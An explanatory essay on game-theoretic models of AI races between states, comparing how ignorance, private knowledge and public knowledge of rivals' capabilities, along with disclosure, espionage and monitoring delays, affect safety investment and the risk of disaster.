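# Sharing, Signalling and Spying Between States in an AI Race

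## What rivals in an AI race know about each other, and how they can change it

An AI race between states is a competition to be first to build artificial intelligence powerful enough to shift the balance of power between them. It is a technology race, in which states try to build something new, rather than an ordinary arms build-up, in which they accumulate more of a weapon they already know how to make. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent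 on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and they worry that the United States could provoke a race that it believes is already under way.

A state's guess about its rival's progress affects whether it races at all. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. The guess also limits how cautious a state thinks it can be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers should slow down so that work on risks can keep up, but that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. On that view, the size of the lead is the most important number in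 AI policy. But when Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still looks like science fiction to many policymakers, but they think the danger would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They also see danger in ignorance, because two states that misjudge the balance of power may both expect to win a fight. So it isn't clear in advance whether knowing more about each other would make rivals safer.

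### Four kinds of information

Position information is knowledge of what a rival's best systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Know-how is knowledge that helps build the technology, such as training methods, chip designs or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it). A state can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, it may know exactly how good its rival's model is but not how to make one.

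Safety methods are also a kind of know-how, but the incentives for sharing them are different. An AI disaster could harm every state, so a leader may gain if its rival adopts its safety methods, whereas it would lose ground if the rival adopted its training methods. The two kinds of method can overlap, because a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful.

A rival's intentions also matter: whether it means to race, whether it would slow down if the other side did, and what it would do if it won. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint in which one possible situation is that both states would prefer to pause but each fears the other will carry on. Each needs to know what the other will do, so even perfect knowledge of each other's positions in the race would not solve the problem. Statements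 of good intentions may not solve it either, because a state can easily claim intentions it doesn't have.

One act can convey several of these at once. Suppose that a company in the state of Arden publishes the weights of its best model together with a technical report. Engineers in the rival state of Brell can test the model and learn that Arden has got at least this far. They can also use and modify the model, and learn from the report how the company trained it. If the report explains how the company stopped the model from helping with biological weapons, they gain a safety method as well. They learn little about Arden's intentions, because the company may just have wanted customers. If the company had published only its test scores, Brell would have gained position information but nothing that it could build with.

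### What a state can do about it

Voluntary disclosure means giving a rival true information that a state could have withheld, for instance by letting the rival's inspectors test a model. A demonstration is a public display of capability meant to change what a rival believes or does. The two overlap, but a demonstration can mislead because a state may show its best result and hide the failures. Demonstrations persuade best when they are costly signals, meaning displays that would be too expensive for a state without the capability to produce.

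A state may instead conceal its capabilities, and not only to protect know-how. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that even a proof of concept can spur rivals to compete harder. They also say that demonstrating a capability may deter a rival, and cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

Espionage means taking information that a rival tries to keep secret. Stolen information about a rival's position changes what a state believes about the gap between them, while stolen know-how can change the gap itself. A state can combine spying with other choices, such as hiding its own programme.

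The choices of both sides together produce an information regime, meaning a state of affairs about who knows what. The standard models compare three.

| Regime | Who knows what about capabilities | How rivals could arrive there |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Neither state knows even its own capability | The technology is so new that a state cannot tell what its resources will yield |
| Private information | Each state knows only its own | Both conceal, and neither spies successfully |
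| Public information | Each state knows both | Both disclose or demonstrate truthfully, or espionage makes secrets impossible to keep |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, defended the no-information regime for the AI research of their day. They argued that organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Still, a state surely knows something about its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the regime as a lower bound on what states know and regard private information as the more realistic case.

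Real rivals may fit none of the three regimes. If only Brell spies, Brell knows both positions and Arden knows only its own. If Arden does not suspect the spying, it changes only Brell's behaviour, whereas an open disclosure can change the behaviour of both. The two papers take the regime as given and do not cover these mixed cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure and spying as a next step for research.

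### Why knowledge affects safety

Both models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. A state cannot spend the same effort on lowering the risk of disaster and on winning, so it can improve its chances of winning by taking less care. The winner deploys its technology, which either works or causes a disaster that harms everyone. A state values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0.

A state's view of a rival's safe victory depends on enmity. At enmity 0 the state does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it sees the rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be ruinous whoever won.

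The other quantity is decisiveness, written *m*, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It is low when progress depends on luck or a search through many ideas, and high when the remaining steps are clear, as when a technology is a new version of an existing one.

Suppose two equally capable states start out completely safe, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. One considers cutting safety, which would raise its chance of winning to 60 percent but create a 10 percent risk of disaster if it won.

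- At enmity 1 the state values only its own safe victory. The cut is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.50 for staying careful, so the state cuts.
- At enmity 0 staying careful is worth 1, because somebody is sure to win safely. The cut is worth 0.94, so the state stays careful.
- If the race is less decisive and the same cut raises the chance of winning only to 52 percent, the cut is worth 0.47 even at enmity 1, and the state again stays careful.

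In the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, the 60 percent corresponds to a decisiveness of about 4 and the 52 percent to about 0.8.

The rival can make the same calculation, so at enmity 1 and the higher decisiveness, both states cut to 90 percent safety. Their chances are then even again, and each expects 0.45, which is less than at the start. Either state would still gain by cutting again (0.48 against 0.45), and the same is true of the next cut. If they move in steps of ten percentage points, they stop at 60 percent safety, where each expects 0.30. A further cut would leave that unchanged, and a step back towards safety would lower it to 0.28.

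This resting point is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In the example, both states would rather have stayed at complete safety than face a 40 percent chance of disaster, but neither can get back there by itself. Armstrong and colleagues describe this process, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others, as one way a real race might reach its equilibrium.

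Information about position matters because it changes each side's estimate of its odds of winning. If a leader would win nine times in ten when both sides are careful, the same cut in safety lowers its expected payoff from 0.90 to 0.84, even at enmity 1. A leader that knows how far ahead it is therefore has a reason to stay careful, while one that wrongly believes its rival is level will take needless risks. The laggard, with one chance in ten, still gains a little from the cut, which raises its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.13. The effect of revealing the true positions therefore depends on what they are and who learns them.

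### Why AI is an awkward case

Unlike the early nuclear programmes, which governments ran, most AI capability is held by private companies. This is also true in China, where 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* lists technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Because companies hold the capability, a government may be unsure of its own side's position, let alone its rival's. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) argues that as research has become less open, people who see only public information are likely to have a flawed picture, and that states need technical staff who can form a view independently of the companies.

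Sometimes companies, rather than the state, decide what to disclose or conceal. Most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours. A company can have commercial reasons for doing so that are unrelated to what Beijing wants Washington to know.

AI know-how is also unusually easy to move. Someone who steals a bomb design must still produce the uranium or plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights can use them immediately if they have enough chips to run them. A rival can get some of the benefit without a break-in through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, so a company can leak know-how through the service it sells. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls on chips and an American-led crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese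 developers.

A rival's position in the race is hard to observe from outside. The New Indian Express piece contrasts AI with the missiles that American and Soviet negotiators capped in the SALT agreements. A satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from above as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Rendall and colleagues likewise write that AI "escapes easy counting".

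Companies also have unreleased AI systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible to a rival only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes breaking a joint slowdown more tempting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes a similar finding about hidden capabilities to Fudenberg and Koh. Both results concern firms, but a state that could hide its best system would seem to face the same temptation.

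Outsiders do have benchmarks, the public tests on which developers and independent groups score models, but these can be read in surprisingly different ways. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and according to the headline of Ahmed's article they are falling up to nine months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The time and performance figures may be consistent, since a few points of performance can represent months of work. But readers in Washington and Beijing could form very different ideas of how close the race is.

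Even if people agreed on the size of the lead, they could still disagree about how to respond. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, saw a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry, since "every month counts". Qian observes that a widely used index has consistently shown China behind, yet the belief that China is about to catch up persists, partly because people suspect it has an advantage that the tests miss. She attributes this belief mostly to anxiety sustained by selective evidence. She seems right about many of the claims she examines, such as the idea that abundant electricity will win China the race. But the suspicion that the tests miss something is harder to dismiss, because a released model's score shows only the minimum that its developer can do.

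Each state has to choose what to disclose, demonstrate, conceal and spy on while its rival makes the same choices. What would each state choose, and how would those choices affect the speed and danger of the race?

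## Models that compare ignorance, private knowledge and public knowledge

Two models compare how dangerous an AI race is under ignorance, private knowledge and public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the original as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. They concluded that information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck to the race and found that this conclusion holds only when luck plays a small part.

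### A race without luck

In the 2013 model, each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, the capability spread, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

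Because capability and safety have the same units, µ also measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake any rival by giving up a tenth of full safety. If µ is 10, most capability gaps are too large to close even by giving up all safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for any number of teams. With two states, Arden and Brell, the algebra is short.

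Suppose that neither state knows even its own capability. Each is equally likely to win, and in equilibrium both choose the same safety. If Arden cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the cut gains Arden ε*es*/µ. But Arden would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

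*s* = µ / 2*e*

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

Now suppose that each state knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. In equilibrium the more capable state always wins, so a state's chance of winning is *x*/µ. A state near the bottom of the range hardly ever wins, so it gives up very little by being reckless. A state near the top has a likely victory to protect. More capable states therefore spend more on safety, which bunches the scores together, and a small cut overtakes more possible rivals than it otherwise would. If *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the balance of gain and cost becomes *es* = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is

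*s* = *x* / (1 + *e*)

again with a maximum of 1.

When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Call it ∆. To catch a leader with safety *s*, the laggard would have to drop its own safety to *s* − ∆. Winning that way is worth *s* − ∆ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can afford to be careful up to the point where these are equal, which is

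*s* = ∆ / *e*

For example, with enmity 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The laggard could catch up only by lowering its safety to 0.3, which would give it a payoff of 0.3, the same as letting the leader win. If the gap is 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

### Why private and public knowledge change places

The probability of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all the winners that chance could produce. Here it is for two pairs of states.

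| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, wide spread (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Milder rivals, narrow spread (*e* = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. It doesn't always remove the danger (at enmity 1 and µ = 1 the risk is 0.5), but in this model it is never worse than private or public knowledge. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of winning, and it won't risk that chance for a small improvement in its odds.

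Whether private or public knowledge carries more risk depends on the rivals. With no information or public information, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to *e*. That ratio is 2 in both rows, so the risk in those two columns stays the same. With private information, the risk depends on the ratio of µ to 1 + *e*, which is 1 for the bitter rivals and 0.67 for the milder ones. Halving both enmity and the spread therefore does less to calm states that cannot see each other.

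Among the milder rivals, even the most capable state possible chooses a safety of only 0.67 when its knowledge is private, because its rival might be almost as capable. With public knowledge, a lead of 0.5 would be enough for it to choose complete safety. Among the bitter rivals, the most capable state possible chooses complete safety even when its knowledge is private. With public knowledge, it would need a lead of 1 to do so, and the lead is smaller than that in three out of four races.

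Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the conditions that produce a reckless winner. With private knowledge, a reckless winner must have low capability, so every other team must be weak too. With two teams, the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/µ². With public knowledge, the two best teams only have to be close in capability, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when capabilities are widely spread.

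The abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" states that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. This is too strong, since the less hostile rivals in the table would be safer if they knew each other's capabilities. The body of the paper makes this exception clear. It suggests encouraging teams to share more when enmity and the spread are both low, and to keep what they know secret when either is high. It adds that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore any agreement to slow down.

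More competitors usually raise the risk, though private knowledge can again be an exception. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under private knowledge from 0.56 to 0.72. At µ = 4, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the slightest lead in score wins for certain. If capabilities are public, both states also know exactly how small a cut would change the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. They replace the certain win with a logistic contest, in which state *i*'s chance of winning against state *j* is

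e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. The 0.1 cut in safety that gave one of two evenly matched states a 60 percent chance of winning at *m* = 4 would give it a 65 percent chance at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20.

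The payoffs are as before, with enmity now written η. A state's expected payoff is its own safety times its chance of winning, plus (1 − η) times its rival's safety times the rival's chance of winning. The equilibria are as follows:

- With no information, both states choose *s* = µ / 2η[*F*(µ) − *F*(0)], where *F* is the probability distribution of a state's capability after adding luck. More luck makes the bracket smaller, so both states take more care.
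- With private information, a state with capability *x* chooses the integral of *F*(*c*)^η over all values of *c* up to *x*, divided by *F*(*x*)^η. As in the 2013 model, more capable states are safer.
- With public information there is one equilibrium for each gap, but no general formula for it. Two states that know they are exactly level have a simple solution, *s* = 2/η*m*.

The maximum is 1 in every case. As luck disappears, these results become µ/2η, *x*/(1 + η) and, for a leader under public information, ∆/η.

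The main findings are Propositions 4 and 5. Under no information and private information, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero (Proposition 4). For public information, the paper proves only that a perfectly decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck. Ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but whether private knowledge is safer than public knowledge depends on *m* (Proposition 5).

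### What states discover about the gap

The second half of Proposition 5 holds because states that know each other's positions may find either that they are far apart, which eases the race, or that they are close, which intensifies it. Solving the public-information game for η = 0.9 and *m* = 7 shows how large the difference is.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
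|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% | 0.68 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 81% | 0.33 |
| 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 91% | 0.06 |

Nearly all of the added caution comes from the leader, and the race becomes safer mainly because a careful leader usually wins. The laggard stays reckless however far behind it is. Public knowledge makes weak laggards only slightly more careful at these settings, although Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it can stop them from cutting corners. The weakest possible state chooses a safety of about 0.19 when it knows only its own capability, and about 0.25 when it can see that its rival is far ahead. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that a government can make its rival careful by showing off a big lead, at least when enmity is high.

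Whether public knowledge helps on average depends on how common the narrow gaps are and how badly states behave in them. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate the three regimes with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, and find that private knowledge is the most dangerous regime below about *m* = 6 and public knowledge above it. The model gives these risks on either side of the crossing:

| Decisiveness | No information | Private | Public |
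|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| *m* = 7 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| *m* = 20 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| No luck at all | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

More luck makes states more careful, and the effect is stronger when capabilities are public than when they are private. When capabilities are public, the leader gives up much of its lead to be safer, so the two states' scores end up close together. A little more luck then sharply reduces what either state can gain by neglecting safety. With private knowledge, the winner is typically further ahead in score, so a little more luck changes the odds less.

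The hazard of public knowledge is therefore greatest in races that are very decisive but not perfectly so. At *m* = 20 it adds about six percentage points to the risk. With no luck at all, private and public knowledge are almost exactly as dangerous as each other, at about 0.495. The authors mention that the risk under public knowledge falls mildly above *m* = 20, but they don't draw attention to how little of the hazard is left at the limit. They do print a condition for public knowledge to be the more dangerous regime in a perfectly decisive race:

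µ > [(η + 1)³ + η²] / 3η

The cube looks like a misprint. The 2013 formulas give (η + 1)², and only where µ is at least η + 1, so the condition does not apply to the simulated race. For the bitter rivals in the earlier table, the cube would make public knowledge the more dangerous only if µ were above 3, but the risks at µ = 2 are already 0.42 and 0.33.

The crossing at 6 also depends on the settings, so it should not be read as a threshold for real races. For the milder rivals (enmity 0.5 and µ = 1), public knowledge is the safer of the two even in a race without luck.

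Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and it isn't obvious how to. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident people are about the remaining steps. They expect races to become more decisive as they near the end. If so, the best policy on openness changes during the race, because publicity about capabilities helps early on and does harm later.

In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs published their results regularly and still invested in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. This is weak evidence, since we don't know how much the labs would have invested if they couldn't see each other's results. They also warn readers against changing their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

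### Careless losers, enmity and regime type

The basic model counts only the winner's precautions. This may be too optimistic for AI, since a state that comes second can still run dangerous experiments or deploy an unsafe system. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner contribute a share γ of overall safety, between half and all of it, and the loser contribute the rest.

The risk rises in all three regimes as the loser's share grows. One reason is that each state still loses all the speed its own precautions take up but now gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. Losers also tend to be weaker states, which take less care. In a race with no luck and no information, at µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the risk rises from 0.20 when only the winner counts to 0.56 when the two count equally.

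If enmity is below its maximum, weak states take more care than before, because their precautions matter even if they lose. This only partly offsets the other effects. It also makes moderately strong states the riskiest under private knowledge, and those states are more likely to win. The paper's summary suggests that policymakers who worry about disasters caused by losers should pay more attention to the strongest competitors, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

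Greater enmity lowers safety or leaves it unchanged in every regime. Under public knowledge, risk rises faster at low enmity than at high. With µ = 0.72 and no luck, the risk is about 0.25 at enmity 0.2, 0.53 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 1. Two moderately hostile states may therefore face most of the risk that bitter enemies would. The curve of risk against enmity bends more sharply as the race becomes more decisive or the loser's share in safety grows.

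In the last extension, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. The assumption is that democracies mind more than autocracies, because democracies fight wars in ways that lose fewer lives. Safety then falls as autocracies become more common in the race. Part of the fall comes from the democracies, which choose less safety against a reckless autocracy than against another democracy. The mechanism is plausible, but casualties in war may be weak evidence of how governments treat the risk of an AI accident. The extension would work equally well if one state feared a disaster more than its rival for some other reason.

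### How much depends on the assumptions

In both models, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If some safety work also makes a system more useful, the loss is smaller, and this can change the results considerably. In the 2013 model, halving the loss has the same effect as doubling the capability spread. For the milder rivals, it would reduce the risk from 0.56 to 0.19 with private knowledge and from 0.42 to 0.23 with public knowledge. Both falls are larger than the difference between the two regimes, and private knowledge becomes the safer of the two. Using these models to advise on disclosure therefore requires an estimate of how much safety slows AI development, which is disputed.

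The models hold capability fixed too. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that technology races are generally too short for states to expand their military budgets much. This assumption is harder to defend for AI, where a state that learns it is behind may buy more chips or hire more researchers. In the models, it can respond only by taking less care. The models also leave out know-how, so neither can represent Brell stealing Arden's designs. If that theft narrowed a publicly known gap from 0.72 to 0.36, the risk in the table of gaps would rise from 0.33 to 0.58.

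Another assumption is that a disaster harms every state equally, and that the bitterest rivals consider one just as bad as a win for the other side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), allows a disaster to be worse than defeat even for the bitterest rivals. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. The harm from the disaster, *C*, can be greater than the value of winning, which is 1.

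Their formulas use the same kind of contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues. If two states are level in a winner-takes-all race, at a decisiveness equivalent to *m* = 10, a mutual pause holds when *C* is above about 1.6, because neither state would then gain by breaking it. *C* would have to be above about 8.9 for each state to pause even if the other raced. At the equivalent of *m* = 5, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. So a state that thinks losing control of AI would be several times as bad as winning would be good has a selfish reason to stop, provided it expects its rival to stop too. Between the two thresholds, the decision depends on what the rival intends, so knowing the rival's position in the race isn't enough.

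Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap between the states out of their model. They conjecture that more uncertainty would make a pause easier to sustain, and cite the 2013 paper in support. Given what Emery-Xu and colleagues found, this may be true only of very decisive races.

In that model, *C* is the same for both states, and greater danger eventually makes them stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite for a catastrophe that would hit everyone. A higher risk widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy anyway, even at an expected loss, because holding back does not protect a state from a disaster that its rival causes. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one state's restraint makes the world much safer. The 2025 paper finds that private liability, a cost that falls on whoever deploys the unsafe system,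 does deter deployment. That might work for companies, but it is hard to see who would impose it on a great power.

The two main models and the one by Roussel and colleagues are one-shot games, in which states choose once and then find out who won. In a real race, states would see some of each other's moves and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, firms choose their speed at every date. Two tied firms pause if they are only a little beyond what is safe but race if they are far beyond it.

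Both states also know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption, because a state that doesn't think the race is decisive might still cut corners if it believes its rival does. Talk of rapid and certain progress could then make a race more dangerous without giving anyone new information about capabilities. They warn policymakers about such hype, and their example was the excitement over large language models at a time when the experts they cited thought transformative AI was decades away. That judgement now looks wrong, but the warning doesn't depend on it.

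Finally, the states in the model do not choose the information regime. Real states have some influence over it, and they may not choose the one that makes the race safest. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later models, which might explain how the different regimes arise.

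## Models in which rivals watch each other as the race unfolds

In the one-shot models, a state cannot respond to what it sees its rival do. A state that sees its rival sprinting will probably sprint too, but a rival that expects this response may decide not to sprint. How well the threat works depends on how soon each side would notice the other sprinting.

### Why the delay matters

Suppose that Arden and Brell both go slow, and each will carry on doing so until it sees the other sprint. After that it will sprint for the rest of the race. In each period, a state gets:

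- 3 if both go slow
- 6 if it sprints while the other goes slow (the other gets 0)
- 1 if both sprint

Each state values a payoff in the next period at 80 percent of the same payoff now, because it is impatient or because the race might end. Going slow forever is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15, which Arden can compare with what it would get by cheating.

| Periods before Brell notices | Payoff until then | Payoff afterwards | Total | Gain from cheating |
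|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 2.6 | 17.2 | +2.2 |

Arden ends up with a third less by cheating if Brell notices after one period, but comes out ahead if Brell takes three. The longer delay gives Arden more time to benefit and pushes the punishment further into the future, which Arden cares less about.

More patient states can tolerate longer delays in detecting cheating. If each state valued the next period at 90 percent of this one, cheating wouldn't be worthwhile until the delay reached five periods. At 50 percent, it would be worthwhile even if Brell noticed after one period. So if both sides think the race is nearly over, their existing monitoring may no longer deter cheating.

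A lasting lead strengthens the incentive to cheat. Suppose that Arden's head start is worth an extra 1 per period after Brell responds. Arden then does better by cheating than by complying (17.2 against 15), even if Brell takes only two periods to respond.

Even instant detection does not guarantee restraint. If each state expects the other to sprint, both will sprint, because a state that slowed down alone would get 0 instead of 1.

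### Capabilities that become visible late

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, applies a similar threat to two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than full-speed development. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If either firm exceeds that limit, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing together at speed *g*, which keeps both firms within the limit.

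A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. When the firms can see each other at all times, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as costly as it really is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
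- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

In the middle range, the choice depends on what the rival intends. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead is right at the limit of what is safe. If its rival will start pacing once it catches up, the leader does best to slow down and wait. If the rival will never slow down, waiting and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, against 0.3448 for racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going.

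The paper then adds the deployment lag, *L*, during which a rival cannot see a firm's internal progress. A firm that starts racing has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by the time its rival responds, and it never loses that lead. For example, if safety research moves at half of full speed, a one-year lag gives the firm a lead of half a year of full-speed progress.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag, because cheating would be too dangerous for the cheater. If it is between the two and never reaches the upper cutoff at any level of capability, pacing works only up to a maximum lag.

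The paper gives an equation for this maximum but no numerical values. The table shows solutions to that equation for a constant disaster rate, using the growth and discount rates from the illustration above (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3).

| Disaster rate beyond the safe level | Longest lag that allows pacing | Lag as a share of the average time to disaster in a race |
|---|---|---|
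| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous the firms think the technology is, and also on how patient they are. These firms are very impatient. Halving their discount rate would raise the 20 percent in the middle row to 47 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Such a commitment makes pacing possible in more cases, but racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes a finding on hidden capabilities to them, but this is the same result, so it is not separate evidence.

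### Waiting for the other side to stop

Rivals that are already racing face a different problem, since one of them has to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling, where the disaster rate has risen to equal the proportional gain in profit that a firm would get from advancing slightly further while its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to go on alone.

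Now suppose a firm stops, but its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay tends to be long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop, but nothing ensures that the firms will end up in one.

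In an example with a constant disaster rate λ and discount rate *r*, racing forever is an equilibrium when the rate at which news arrives is below

*r*α / (λ − α + β)

With the paper's numbers (*r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), this is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 units of time. Disaster takes only one unit on average, so at the threshold the rival has just a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster strikes. Stopping is still worth the risk because a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, while racing forever is worth about 1.2. Very slow monitoring can therefore be enough when both sides know that the race will probably kill them. Firms need faster monitoring if they are more impatient or gain more from advancing.

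When monitoring is fast enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but they may overshoot the ceiling because each would rather wait for the other to stop first. As the average delay falls, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

Faster monitoring can also make things worse if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, whatever it sees. Two rational firms could still stop at the same moment without waiting for proof, but either might prefer to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Faster monitoring makes waiting more attractive, but if both firms wait, neither gets the confirmation it needs to stop.

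This example uses the same numbers and assumes that each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. A simultaneous stop is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival would follow quickly.

At these settings, the reversal occurs only if the chance of a rational rival is between about 7 and 12 percent, but this range depends on the discount rate. If the firms discounted the future five times as heavily, the same formulas would give a range of about 22 to 36 percent, a less extreme level of distrust. A partial improvement in monitoring could then do harm even though a large one would help.

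### What a laggard does when it sees the gap

The rivals discussed so far have been level or nearly level. A rival that is well behind may give up when it sees the gap, which economists call the discouragement effect. Fudenberg and Koh trace it to models of research races from the 1980s, including two by Harris and Vickers, in which firms observe each other's progress and respond.

Suppose Brell gains 1 if it wins and gives up 0.15 by staying in the race. If Brell can't see Arden's position and guesses that it has a one in three chance of winning, it stays in. If it learns that its chance is only one in ten, it drops out, and Arden can then slow down. But if Brell learns that it is almost level, it has a strong reason to continue.

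Hostility weakens the effect. If Brell also counts Arden's victory as a loss of 1, the difference between winning and losing is 2. A one-in-ten chance of winning is then worth 0.2, which is more than the cost of staying in.

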